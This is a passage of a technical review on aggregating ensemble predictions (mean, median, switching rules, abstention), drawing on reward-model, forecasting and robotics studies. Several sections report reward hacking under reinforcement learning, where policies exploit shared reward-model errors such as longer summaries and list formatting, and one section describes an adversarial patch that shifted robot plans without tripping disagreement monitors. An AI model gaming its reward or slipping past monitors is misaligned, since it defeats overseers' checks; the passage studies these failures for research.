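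The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed on summaries that one of them had selected. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries for each Reddit post, it gave its choices an average reward of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave those choices 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Summaries chosen at random averaged 0.67. The selected summaries' high scores were therefore partly error, and models with the same pretraining shared some of that error.

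The next table shows how often the selected answer beat an ordinary answer from the same language model, with a larger reward model as the judge. All results are for the largest reward models. "Mean minus SD" subtracts the members' standard deviation from their mean, which penalises disagreement.

| Rule | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Dialogue, same pretraining | Dialogue, different pretraining |
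|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus SD | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Every ensemble did better than a single reward model, which reached 85.3% for summaries and 77.9% for dialogue. Different pretraining improved the results under every rule. The median never had a higher win rate than the mean in the twelve comparisons across model sizes, tasks and types of ensemble, and it trailed by up to 1.8 percentage points. None of these reward models had a fault that made its scores absurd, so the median had little to protect against.

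In reinforcement learning, neither the median nor the mean was clearly better. With the largest reward models and the weakest penalty for moving away from the original model, the median earned slightly more reward than the mean on summaries when the members had different pretraining (2.43 against 2.37), but less when they had the same pretraining (2.21 against 2.36). With the smallest reward models, neither rule prevented reward hacking. When these members had different pretraining, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the larger model's score from −0.34 to −0.82 for the mean and from −0.32 to −0.87 for the median.

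Some errors appeared in every member. Training for better summaries roughly doubled their length and made them copy more of the original text. Rewarding factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led them to leave out numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the training data to about 50%, both when training used the whole ensemble and when it used any one of three of the five members alone. These tests used the mean, but the median would probably have allowed the same behaviour, since three of five members are a majority.

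More recent work also favours the mean, although it does not include the median. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested ensembles of five reward models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On a standard set of paired answers, the mean chose the better answer 84.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for a rule that subtracts half the variance, 82.9% for a single model and 82.4% for the minimum. This test involved no optimisation against the ensemble. The members also disagreed no more on unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text, than on ordinary chat, so penalising their disagreement would do little to discourage unfamiliar answers.

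Singha's method reduces rewards wherever the ensemble's members or the human raters disagree. It cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple simulated environments with simulated human raters. But the method assumes that larger reward errors come with more disagreement, which is false for errors that all members share, such as the preference for long summaries.

### How selection magnifies errors

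The more candidates a system can choose from, the more likely it is that at least one has a score that is much too high. Afrin and Shihab bound this effect for the mean of a panel's scores. They assume that the mean's error zₖ on each of K candidates has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, meaning that the expected value of exp(t·zₖ) is at most exp(t²v/2) for every t.

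The selected candidate's error cannot exceed the largest of the K errors. For any positive t, exp(t × largest error) is one of the K terms exp(t·zₖ), so it is no larger than their sum, and the sum has an expected value of at most K·exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

expected largest error ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v), which gives

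expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K).

An offset that applies to every answer to a prompt adds to the overstatement but does not affect which answer wins. The expected loss of quality, compared with choosing the best candidate, is at most twice this limit. For five judges whose errors each have a variance of 1, the limits are:

| Correlation between judges | Variance of the mean's error (v) | 4 candidates | 32 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
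|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates, doubling as that number rises from 4 to 256. Adding judges lowers the limit, but not below the level set by the error they share. With 32 candidates and a correlation of 0.5 between judges' errors, the limit is 2.0 for five judges and would be 1.9 for an unlimited number.

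The result covers the mean and any weighted mean with fixed weights. It does not cover the median, because a different judge can be in the middle for each candidate. A cruder limit of the same kind is easy to derive for the median of five judges. Its error can exceed t only if at least three judges' errors do. If each judge's error exceeds t with probability p, the expected number that do is 5p, so the chance of three or more is at most 5p/3. Allowing for K candidates and normal-like tails with variance s², the selected answer's overstatement is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

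s × √(2 log(5K/(3δ))).

This limit also grows with the square root of log K. For 32 candidates, s = 1 and δ = 5%, it is 3.7. The corresponding limit for the mean is 2.8 if the correlation is 0.5. The median is not necessarily worse, because the median's limit ignores any benefit from combining the judges.

Actual losses can be well below these limits. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, with normal errors. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its limit. A selected answer usually wins partly because it is good, and the limits don't account for this.

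Afrin and Shihab also ran a test with real reward models. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. Choosing the solution with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the reward model that had done best on separate data. Using the minimum score, a penalty for disagreement, or weights based on the models' error correlations gave 10.8% in each case, which is not a clear improvement on the mean. Only 3% of the small model's solutions were correct, so the test had little power to distinguish between the rules. It did not include the median.

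### What larger ensembles converge to

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study what happens when training makes the best possible use of a flawed reward. If λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward/λ).

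An error in the reward therefore has an exponential effect. Overrating an answer by 1 multiplies its odds relative to a correctly rated answer by exp(1/λ), which is about 7 for λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 for λ = 0.1.

Suppose the reward is the mean of n reward models drawn independently from the same training process. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the trained model's true quality approaches what it would be if the model were trained on the process's average reward. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many reward models. The result approaches the ideal if the average reward equals the true reward, but if the reward models share a bias, it approaches the result of training on that bias. This is consistent with the long summaries and lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

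The proof uses only the distance between the combined reward and the reward it converges to, so a similar argument should work for the median. The median would converge to the true reward only if, for each answer, training were as likely to produce a reward model that overrates the answer as one that underrates it.

The guarantee may mean little for the ensembles people build. The gap is at most a constant times the distance between the two rewards, and in the worst case that constant is exp(2m/λ)/λ, where m is the largest possible reward. With m = 1 and λ = 0.1, it is almost five billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles, so it is not known how quickly the gap closes in practice.

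## Does switching to the median under high disagreement improve reliability?

The mean is more accurate on some inputs and the median on others, so it seems sensible to use both. A switching rule gives the mean when the members of an ensemble agree and the median when they don't. With a threshold T, it works as follows:

1. Compute the mean, the median and the standard deviation (SD) of the members' predictions.
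2. If the SD is at most T, answer with the mean.
3. If the SD is above T, answer with the median.

The hospital forecasts of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 54 have an SD of 17. With T = 10, the rule gives the median, 12. If the fifth model predicted 20 instead of 54, the SD would be 3.5 and the rule would give the mean, 13.2.

The switching rule uses the median when disagreement is above a threshold and the mean when it is below. It can beat both always using the mean and always using the median only if the median is more accurate where disagreement is high and the mean is more accurate where it is low. If the median is at least as accurate in both ranges, always using it does at least as well as switching and needs no threshold. The same is true of the mean.

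### Equal spread with different causes

A large spread does not show that there is an outlier. The three ensembles in the table all have a mean of 20 and an SD of about 17, so a rule based on the SD treats them alike. (The last one includes a negative number, so it could be forecasts of a change in admissions but not of admissions themselves.)

| Ensemble | Predictions | Median | Median absolute deviation | Effect of switching |
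|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outlier | 10, 11, 12, 13, 54 | 12 | 1 | Almost ignores the outlier |
| Two camps | 6, 6, 6, 41, 41 | 6 | 0 | Picks the larger camp |
| Even spread | −4, 8, 20, 32, 44 | 20 | 12 | None |

Switching to the median changes the answer most in the case with two camps, where the median depends on a single model's prediction. If one of the three lower models changed its prediction to 41, the median would jump from 6 to 41.

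Suppose five ensemble members split 3–2 between two predictions that are 35 apart, and one of the predictions is exactly right. If the majority is right, the mean is off by 14 and the median by 0. If the minority is right, the mean is off by 21 and the median by 35. The median therefore has lower expected absolute error if the majority is right more than 50% of the time, but lower expected squared error only if it is right more than 80% of the time. When the members are independent and equally accurate, a 3–2 majority is exactly as reliable as a single member. Switching to the median therefore helps someone who wants to avoid large errors only if each member is right more than 80% of the time.

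The median absolute deviation (MAD) is no better as a trigger. With a threshold of 5, it would trigger a switch only for the evenly spread ensemble, where switching has no effect. The gap between the mean and the median shows when the choice of rule matters, since it is 0 for the evenly spread ensemble, but it is larger for the two camps (14) than for the outlier (8).

Spread also depends on the scale used to measure it. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies methods from wargaming to AI judges, describes four judges who each gave a submission a difficulty and a modifier that partly offsets it. Their difficulties were 14, 11, 17 and 12, and their modifiers were 3, 3, 9 and 6. Together, these numbers implied odds of success of 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%. The difficulties alone look like strong disagreement, but the judges who gave the highest and lowest difficulties had given the same odds.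 A rule that switched to the median when the difficulties were widely spread would have reacted mostly to how the judges split their assessments between difficulty and modifier.

### How far apart the mean and the median can be

The mean and the median never differ by more than one standard deviation. If m is the median, then

|x̄ − m| ≤ average of |xᵢ − m| ≤ average of |xᵢ − x̄| ≤ SD.

The first step holds because x̄ − m is the average of the differences xᵢ − m, and positive and negative differences can cancel, which makes the size of their average smaller than the average of their absolute values. The second holds because the median minimizes the total distance to the members. The third holds because the average of a set of distances is never larger than the square root of their average square. For the hospital forecasts, the four quantities are 8, 9.2, 13.6 and 17.0.

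With an odd number of members, n, the mean and median can differ by at most √((n − 1)/(n + 1)) standard deviations, a little less than the general limit of one. For five members the limit is 0.82, which is reached when three members agree on one value and the other two agree on another. With one very distant outlier among five members, the difference is about half a standard deviation.

When disagreement is below the threshold, the switching rule's answer is therefore always within T of the median. Its only possible advantage over the median there is the mean's greater efficiency, which shrinks as the members' errors become more correlated.

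The choice between the median and the mean can matter when AI judges disagree. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle legal consultations, uses the median of three judges and compares it with the mean on 168,383 sets of scores. On the two criteria that need the most professional judgement, using the mean would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05. The difference is largest for splits such as 1, 1 and 0, where the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. The headline measures would have changed by about 0.04 on average. But the comparison has no correct scores to check against, so it doesn't show which rule is more accurate.

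### Faulty members and hard inputs

Whether switching helps depends largely on why the members disagree. Take five members whose errors are independent and normal with variance 1 on 80% of inputs. On the other 20%, consider two possibilities:

- **Faulty member:** one member misses by 20, in a random direction, and the other four are as accurate as usual.
- **Hard input:** all five members have normal errors that are five times as wide as usual.

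Suppose also that the threshold perfectly separates these inputs from the ordinary ones. The table shows the average squared error over all inputs, calculated from standard tables of ordered normal values.

| Rule | Faulty member on 20% of inputs | Hard input 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always the mean | 3.39 | 1.16 |
| Always the median | 0.32 | 1.66 |
| Switching rule | 0.25 | 1.59 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped from each end | 0.26 | 1.32 |

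When some members are faulty, the switching rule is much better than the mean and about a fifth better than the median. When the inputs are hard, it is 37% worse than the mean, because it switches to the less efficient median where the errors are largest. The trimmed mean is nearly as good as the switching rule with faulty members and better with hard inputs, and it doesn't need a threshold.

Errors that all members share make the rule even less useful. If every input also had a shared error with variance 1, each figure in the table would rise by 1, and the switching rule's advantage over the median with faulty members would shrink to 5%.

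If the faulty member can be identified, removing it and averaging the other four is better than taking the median. On the inputs with a fault, this would give an average squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the median.

### Outliers that hide themselves

In a five-member ensemble, no member can be more than three standard deviations from the mean, because an outlier also inflates the standard deviation, an effect statisticians call masking. Looking for a member that far from the mean therefore can't show whether a large spread comes from an outlier.

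To see why, suppose one member is a distance d from the mean. The other n − 1 members' distances from the mean must add up to d on the opposite side, so their squares add up to at least d²/(n − 1). The total of all the squared distances is n × SD², which gives

n × SD² ≥ d² + d²/(n − 1), and therefore d ≤ SD × √(n − 1).

With five members, none can be more than two standard deviations from the mean. In the hospital example, the forecast of 54 is 1.997 standard deviations away, and a forecast of 5,400 would still be just under 2. A member can be more than three standard deviations away only in an ensemble of at least eleven. Two outliers are even harder to detect this way. If the forecasts were 10, 11, 12, 5,400 and 5,400, each faulty forecast would be only 1.2 standard deviations from the mean.

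A robust measure of spread, the median absolute deviation (MAD), avoids this. The forecast of 54 is 42 above the median, or about 28 times the MAD after the usual scaling by 1.48. But the MAD of the two camps is zero, so the predictions of 41 count as infinitely far from the median even though two of the five models agree on them.

Any outlier that inflates the SD enough will trigger the switching rule, so masking doesn't stop the rule from reacting to it. But masking can still distort a threshold based on past spreads. Suppose the SD was 2 on 99 days and 2,155 on one day when a model failed. A threshold set at the average, 23.5, would miss the forecast of 54. A percentile of past spreads would be safer.

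### Jumps at the threshold

The switching rule can also lower the combined forecast when one model raises its prediction. With T = 10, suppose the first four hospital models predict 10, 11, 12 and 13 patients. If the fifth predicts 36, the SD is 9.9 and the combined forecast is the mean, 16.4. If it predicts 37, the SD is 10.2, so the rule switches to the median and the combined forecast drops to 12.

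A lower threshold makes the jumps smaller, since they can't exceed T, but it also brings the rule closer to always using the median. Another option is to blend the mean and the median, giving the median more weight as the SD rises. This removes the jumps but still treats all three ensembles in the first table alike. An equal blend would give 16, 13 and 20.

Huber's estimator has no such jump, and it uses a robust measure of spread, so a single outlier can't inflate the spread enough to go undetected. With the usual settings, it gives 12.1, 6 and 20 for the three ensembles. Like the median, it stays close to the larger group of predictions.

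### Setting the threshold

The threshold has to be set from data, and the choice of data matters. *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (2021) describes a similar trigger for five neural networks that predict people's movements, which fires when the variance of the predicted final positions reaches a threshold tuned on the training data. The networks' predictions tend to differ less on training examples than on new ones, so a threshold that flags 5% of training examples will probably flag more than 5% of new cases.

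A change in conditions can instead make the threshold too high. When Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery in their robot simulation, errors nearly tripled but disagreement fell. A switching rule would have used the median less often, just as the predictions became worse.

High disagreement is also rare by design. If it occurs on 5% of inputs, a record of 200 inputs has only ten for comparing the mean with the median. One extreme error among those ten could determine the threshold.

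### Choosing by the shape of the errors

Statisticians have a long tradition of letting data choose between the mean and the median, but they look at the shape of the error distribution and not at its width. In the 1960s and 1970s, Robert Hogg proposed adaptive estimators that first measure how heavy the tails are. They then use the mean for tails like those of a normal distribution, a trimmed mean for heavier tails, and the median for very heavy ones. One of Hogg's measures is

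Q = (average of the top 5% − average of the bottom 5%) / (average of the top half − average of the bottom half).

Q is about 2.6 for a normal distribution and 3.3 for the double-exponential distribution, which has heavier tails. Doubling every distance leaves Q unchanged. If a hard input produces wide but normally distributed errors, there is therefore no reason to use the median, but the switching rule would still use it.

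Five predictions are too few to measure tails. A common alternative to Q is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distances from the mean divided by SD⁴. It is 3 for a normal distribution and cannot exceed 3.25 for five values. The hospital forecasts have a kurtosis of 3.23, so even an obvious outlier leaves it close to the normal value. Using Hogg's approach with a small ensemble therefore requires a record of many past inputs.

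Pooling the errors in that record without rescaling them brings back the original problem. In the example with hard inputs, the errors are normal on every input, and the mean is always the best rule. But the pooled errors have a kurtosis of about 11, because a mixture of narrow and wide normal distributions has heavy tails. Dividing the errors on each input by their usual size on inputs of that kind before pooling them fixes this.

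Another approach is to choose how much to trim. *Adaptive Choice of Trimming Proportions* (Jurečková, Koenker and Welsh, 1994) studies Jaeckel's proposal to pick the share that gives the lowest estimated variance. With enough data, this is as good as knowing the best share in advance. The effect of estimating the share depends on how the rule treats values near the cut-off. An ordinary trimmed mean either keeps a value or drops it, and estimating the share changes its result by an amount of order n^(−3/4). If the weights fall smoothly to zero instead, the change is of order 1/n. For 10,000 values, ignoring constants, that is 0.001 compared with 0.0001. Abrupt rules, including the switching rule, are thus more sensitive to a badly estimated setting.

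The exact share trimmed often matters little. The table shows the efficiency of ordinary trimmed means in large samples, as calculated by Jurečková and colleagues. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has heavy tails, but lighter ones than the Cauchy distribution.

| Errors | 5% trimmed from each end | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.3% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 72.7% |
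| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 84.8% | 94.1% | 99.6% | 91.5% |
| Cauchy | 22.6% | 42.8% | 70.4% | 88.3% |

A mean that trims 20% of the predictions from each end loses 12% of the efficiency when errors are normal and almost none when they have heavy tails. Even a rule that always chose the better of the mean and the median would do little better than this trimmed mean unless the tails were sometimes extreme.

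*Forecast Combination Under Heavy-Tailed Errors* (Cheng, Wang and Yang, 2018) weights each forecaster by how probable its past errors would be under normal, double-exponential and Student's t distributions, and adds the three results together to avoid choosing a single distribution. The distributions differ in how much one large error lowers a forecaster's weight. Compared with a perfect forecast on the same occasion, an error ten times the typical size multiplies the weight by about 2 × 10⁻²² under the normal distribution, 1/22,000 under the double-exponential, and 1/1,200 under Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom.

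The method did better than standard ones in simulations and on a real data set. It adapts gradually and needs no threshold for disagreement. However, it responds to past errors rather than today's spread, and its output is still a weighted mean, so a forecaster with an excellent record would badly distort the result if it failed today.

### Evidence from typhoon forecasts

Searches of preprints on adaptive, gated and hybrid aggregation found no large head-to-head test of switching from the mean to the median, though one may exist in journals the searches did not cover. The closest test is from typhoon forecasting, where forecasters departed from the mean when the models' predicted tracks were far apart.

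Jeffries and Fukada, in *Consensus approach to track forecasting*, describe how the US military's Joint Typhoon Warning Center introduced this procedure in 2000. Forecasters started with the average of up to five weather models. If the tracks predicted for 72 hours ahead were spread over more than about 417 km, forecasters looked for known types of model error, removed the models they judged to be wrong, and averaged the rest. The table shows the average error of the 72-hour position in the first season.

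| Models available | Average of all models | Average after removing suspect models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 689 km | 839 km |
| 3 | 548 km | 552 km |
| 4 | 320 km | 400 km |
| 5 | 320 km | 387 km |

Removing suspect models never improved the average, and with four or five models it increased the error by more than 20%. A later analysis found that forecasters had often removed models unnecessarily. The center gave them more training and told them to intervene less.

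Sampson, Knaff and Fukada (2007), in *Operational Evaluation of a Selective Consensus in the Western North Pacific Basin*, report that over five years forecasters could not consistently beat the average of all the models by leaving some out. They left models out of about 45% of forecasts in 2000 and only 3% in 2004. The idea remained attractive for longer forecasts, for which forecasters had only four models. Payne (2006), in *Evaluation of causes of large 96-h and 120-h track errors*, hypothesised that removing the right track would beat the average of all four, and looked for physical causes of large errors that forecasters might recognise.

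The typhoon results count against the assumption that a wide spread usually means there is a bad member to exclude. They do not directly test the median, which limits the influence of distant tracks without anyone having to decide which model is wrong. Jeffries and Fukada also describe cases where the median would not have helped. Models often make small typhoons too large, which pushes the predicted tracks towards the pole. When most of the tracks have this bias, the median has it too.

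### Evidence from AI advisers and robots

Ramdowar's study of seven AI investment advisers allows a partial test because it reports both the direction of the mean forecast and the direction most advisers chose. The two directions were always the same in the 436 outcomes where at least six advisers agreed. They differed in 108 of the other 492 outcomes, and the majority was right 50 more times than the mean. Within those 492 outcomes, the majority was more accurate by 8 to 13 percentage points in each of the four batches of forecasts.

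A rule that followed the mean when agreement was high and the majority otherwise would have raised accuracy from 48% to 54%, but so would always following the majority. Even 54% is only slightly better than predicting that every price would rise, which was right 51% of the time. The choice of rule hardly mattered for predicting the size of the price changes, with an average error of 15.15 points for the mean and 15.13 for the median.

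Similarly, when Jiang's simulated robots had intact camera images, the median and the average performed about equally well, so switching back to the average for those images would have improved results little or not at all.

A disagreement trigger can also fail on robots. Jiang placed a misleading patch in the scene, where it affected every camera image and shifted the overlapping plans in almost the same way. The robot's success rate fell to 4%. Two published monitors that measure disagreement between plans were tested with thresholds set from 500 normal attempts. One never raised an alarm, and the other did so in 2% of attempts. Switching to the median would not have helped, because with a weaker version of the patch the median and the standard average both succeeded 19% of the time.

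When Jiang instead altered every image separately, the plans disagreed and both monitors raised alarms in 98% of attempts to move the can, but the robot still never succeeded. A switching rule would probably have chosen the median here, but every plan was corrupted, so there was no majority of sound plans to make the median reliable.

The COVID-19 hubs switched permanently to the median. In the US data, the median scored about the same as the mean in most weeks, so switching between them from week to week could not have improved much on always using the median.

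The best support for choosing between the average and the median based on disagreement is Jose and Winkler's advice to trim more when forecasts vary more. But even their upper limit of 30% trimming is far from the median, so the advice is not evidence for switching abruptly from the average to the median.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A good test must compare the switching rule with always using the median as well as always using the mean, because the mean is often easier to beat. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) combines the first thirty forecasts on each question in forecasting tournaments. The median generally did better than the mean. Several ways of selecting the more promising forecasts significantly improved on the mean of all thirty, but fewer improved on the median.

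The basic experiment needs only an archive of predictions with known outcomes, such as those of the COVID-19 hubs. Researchers would choose the disagreement threshold on the earlier part of the archive and keep it fixed for the later part. On the later part, they would record the average errors of the mean and the median, separately for inputs above and below the threshold. These four numbers and the share of inputs above the threshold determine the average error of switching, of always using the mean, and of always using the median. They also determine the average error of the reversed rule, which uses the median when disagreement is low and is a useful control. The comparison should include a trimmed mean and Huber's estimator, which may do as well without a threshold. Because the aim is reliability, the researchers should report the largest errors as well as the averages.

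The mean's advantage when members agree is difficult to measure. For five members with independent normal errors, about 90 inputs below the threshold would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With a correlation of 0.5 between members, the number rises to about 450, and with 0.9 to about 3,300, because shared error makes the comparison noisier and the difference smaller. Real archives would need more inputs, because forecasts for neighbouring states in the same week tend to be wrong together.

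Researchers can rarely tell from an archive why members disagreed, so a second experiment should control the cause. Using an ensemble of image models, they could corrupt one member's input in some trials and blur the image for all members in others, adjusting the amount of corruption and blur so that the average spread was the same in both. If the switching rule beat the mean only when a single member was corrupted, its trigger would need to detect faulty members and not just a wide spread.

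## What else can be done when members disagree?

The mean, the median and any rule that switches between them produce an answer from the same predictions. When members disagree, a system can instead decline to answer, collect more evidence, or show the disagreement to the person making the decision. Each option has drawbacks, so these options make sense for only some of the cases where members disagree.

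### Declining to answer

An ensemble can be set to answer only when its vote is so lopsided that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Black, Leino and Fredrikson developed this method in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2022) for classifiers whose predictions change with the random seed. The ensemble compares the votes for the leading label with those for the runner-up. If training were equally likely to produce a model that prefers either label, those votes would behave like tosses of a fair coin. The ensemble answers only if a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one 5% of the time or less.

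With five members, even a unanimous vote has a probability of 2 × (½)⁵, or 6.25%, of occurring by chance, so the ensemble always abstains. With ten members, a 9–1 vote is enough (2.1%) but an 8–2 vote is not (10.9%). With twenty, a 15–5 vote is enough (4.1%).

Black and colleagues prove that, on any input, a selective ensemble has at most a 5% chance of giving a different answer from the one the training process produces most often. That most common answer may still be wrong. On six of their seven data sets, at least two single models disagreed on 4% to 10% of test cases. On the seventh, a small set of credit decisions, at least two disagreed on 57%. Selective ensembles never gave conflicting answers. With twenty members, they abstained on 1.4% to 3.6% of cases in the six data sets and 16.5% in the seventh.

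Abstaining made the answers more consistent but barely more accurate. On one data set, used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, an ordinary ensemble of twenty members was wrong 15.8% of the time. The selective ensemble skipped 2.4% of the cases and was wrong on about 15.0% of the rest. The ordinary ensemble got only about half of the skipped cases right, so they were worth skipping, but most of its errors were on cases where the members largely agreed.

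A system can also learn from an ensemble's past mistakes when to abstain. In *DEGRE* (AAAI 2026), Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether an ensemble's diagnosis from a medical image is wrong. The network's two inputs are the highest probability in the ensemble's averaged prediction and the entropy of that prediction. It learns from labelled images that the ensemble did not train on, and the system rejects an image if the predicted chance of error is above a threshold.

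They tested DEGRE on twelve sets of X-ray, CT and MRI images. On their main measure, the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, DEGRE was on average 68.2% lower than a standard ensemble that rejects images by confidence alone. The table shows results for four of the data sets, with five members in each ensemble.

| Images | Average error rate, standard | Average error rate, DEGRE | Share rejected, standard | Share rejected, DEGRE | Accuracy on the rest, standard | Accuracy on the rest, DEGRE |
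|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, X-ray | 0.09% | 0.08% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| COVID-19, CT | 0.58% | 0.20% | 7.8% | 4.3% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Brain haemorrhage, CT | 2.21% | 0.43% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Head haemorrhage, CT | 3.34% | 0.89% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 92.0% | 92.9% |

At the chosen thresholds, DEGRE mostly reduced rejections rather than improving accuracy. The percentages in the last row are consistent with a test set of only 30 images. The standard method rejected five images and DEGRE rejected two. Each accepted two wrong diagnoses.

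The results are also weak evidence for using disagreement. The second input, which the paper calls disagreement, is the entropy of the average prediction. This entropy is just as high when every member is unsure as when confident members contradict each other. With only two labels, the highest probability determines the entropy, so the second input adds no information. Any gain on such tasks must come from something else, perhaps the different weights that DEGRE can give to members.

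A similar problem affects language models trained to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent gains from this training come largely from better answers, not from better decisions about when to abstain.

### Collecting more evidence

If two models disagree, a system can query others. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested a panel that starts with two language models and calls two more only when the first two give different answers. On 500 competition mathematics problems, it was as accurate as the full panel of four (95.6%) with an average of 2.2 calls per problem. On a harder set, it again matched the full panel, at 70%, but needed an average of 3.2 calls. For free-text answers, *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) describes a similar system, which sends a question to several small models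 and then to a larger one if their answers differ in meaning.

Another option is to investigate why the members disagree. In the AIA Forecaster, ten runs of a language model forecast the same event, and a supervisor, also a language model, reads their reasoning and lists the points where they differ. It then searches for evidence on those points, for example to check a claim or find how often similar events have happened. It gives a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is an improvement. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean of the ten runs.

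Alur and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.1125 with the supervisor, compared with 0.1140 for the mean alone. The search seems essential, because a supervisor that only read the forecasts did worse than the mean, and one that had to pick the best of the ten forecasts did worse still (0.1191). The gain over the mean is only 0.0015, about a quarter of what the same system gained by moving its forecasts away from 50%.

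The gain may also depend on the forecaster. In a preliminary test, Murphy tried a version of the supervisor with a different forecaster and found that it did worse than the mean, but gives no figures.

Members can also examine each other's arguments. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), discussion made groups of different models more accurate but did not help groups made up of copies of one model. Giving each member different evidence also encouraged real changes of mind and made members less likely to follow one another.

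A method that needs fewer resources is to ask the same members again in a different way. *RE-PRESENT* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with multiple-choice questions on medicine, science and mathematics. Five language models answer each question, and the system adds up the logarithms of the probabilities they give to each option. If no more than three models agree on an answer, each model gets the question twice more, once with only the two leading options and once with all the options in reverse order. The models work separately and aren't given their earlier answers. The system adds the new log-probabilities to the old ones and picks whichever of the two leading options has the higher total.

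Xiong and colleagues tested one ensemble of small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and one of larger models (14 to 32 billion) on 7,000 questions. The small models disagreed enough to trigger the extra round on 29% of questions, and the larger models did so on 17%. The table shows accuracy on those disputed questions.

| Method | Small models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| First round only | 54.9% | 53.1% |
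| Votes weighted by each model's estimated reliability | 54.9% | 51.7% |
| RE-PRESENT | 58.9% | 57.5% |
| At least one model right in the first round | 89.6% | 91.8% |

The reliability weights came from a classifier that used the answers from both rounds, so the weighted vote used the same new evidence as RE-PRESENT. It did worse, probably because a single reliability score for each model discards information about which options kept their support when the presentation changed.

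Over all questions, RE-PRESENT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 81.5% for the small models, using 43% more text, and from 86.7% to 87.5% for the larger ones, using 28% more. Asking again in the original form took about half as much extra text but raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points for the small models and 0.3 for the larger ones. A method in which the models debated the disputed questions was about as accurate as RE-PRESENT for the small models but processed almost four times as much text in total.

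The extra round also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. When the small models had split 3–2, it corrected 13.1% of the answers and made 6.7% wrong. As the last row of the table shows, at least one model usually had the right answer to a disputed question, but the system still got many of those questions wrong.

### Reporting the disagreement

A forecaster can also report a wider prediction interval when members disagree. The linear pool, which averages the members' probabilities, widens the interval automatically.

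The resulting interval can be too wide. The ambiguity decomposition shows that disagreement makes the mean forecast more accurate than the members are on average, yet disagreement also increases the pool's variance. Suppose the members are well calibrated, each with a variance of 100, and their means differ with a variance of 25. The pool has a variance of 100 + 25 = 125, but the average squared error of its mean is 100 − 25 = 75. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) generalises this result to other error measures, with the pool overstating its uncertainty by twice the disagreement. But if the members are overconfident, the extra width can help, as it did for the influenza forecasts.

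When the members' predictions fall into separate groups, an interval hides the most useful information, which is that the groups exist. Suppose the five models in the earlier example, which predict 6, 6, 6, 41 and 41, are forecasting hospital admissions, and the ward needs an extra nurse if there are more than 30. The mean of 20 and the median of 6 both suggest that the ward doesn't need one, but a manager who is told that three models predict 6 admissions and two predict 41 can see that it might. Averaging the members' quantiles would also hide the groups, but, as *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) points out, averaging their probabilities can preserve them.

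Weather forecasters routinely report the camps that ensemble members fall into. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), for example, groups members that predict similar large-scale weather patterns. As ECMWF's *ENS cluster products* explains, the member closest to the centre of each group represents it, so users see a few complete forecasts instead of one blurred average. ECMWF's *Clustering* acknowledges that condensing the ensemble can lose important information.

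Reporting each group of predictions separately leaves the decision to the user, who may infer more from the groups than the evidence supports. If two of five models predict 41 admissions, that does not mean the chance of 41 admissions is 40%, especially if those two models share data or assumptions.

### When does a referral pay?

If a system abstains, someone else usually has to decide. Suppose a wrong answer costs L, a referral to a person costs r, a share f of the flagged answers are wrong, and the person gets a share h of the flagged cases wrong. Accepting a flagged answer costs fL on average, and referring it costs r + hL. Referral is therefore cheaper when

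f > h + r/L.

In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, a disagreement threshold flags 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 190 right ones, so 17.4% of the flagged cases (40/230) are wrong. If a wrong answer costs €500, accepting a flagged case costs €87 on average. The table shows the cost of referring the case instead, at €30 per review.

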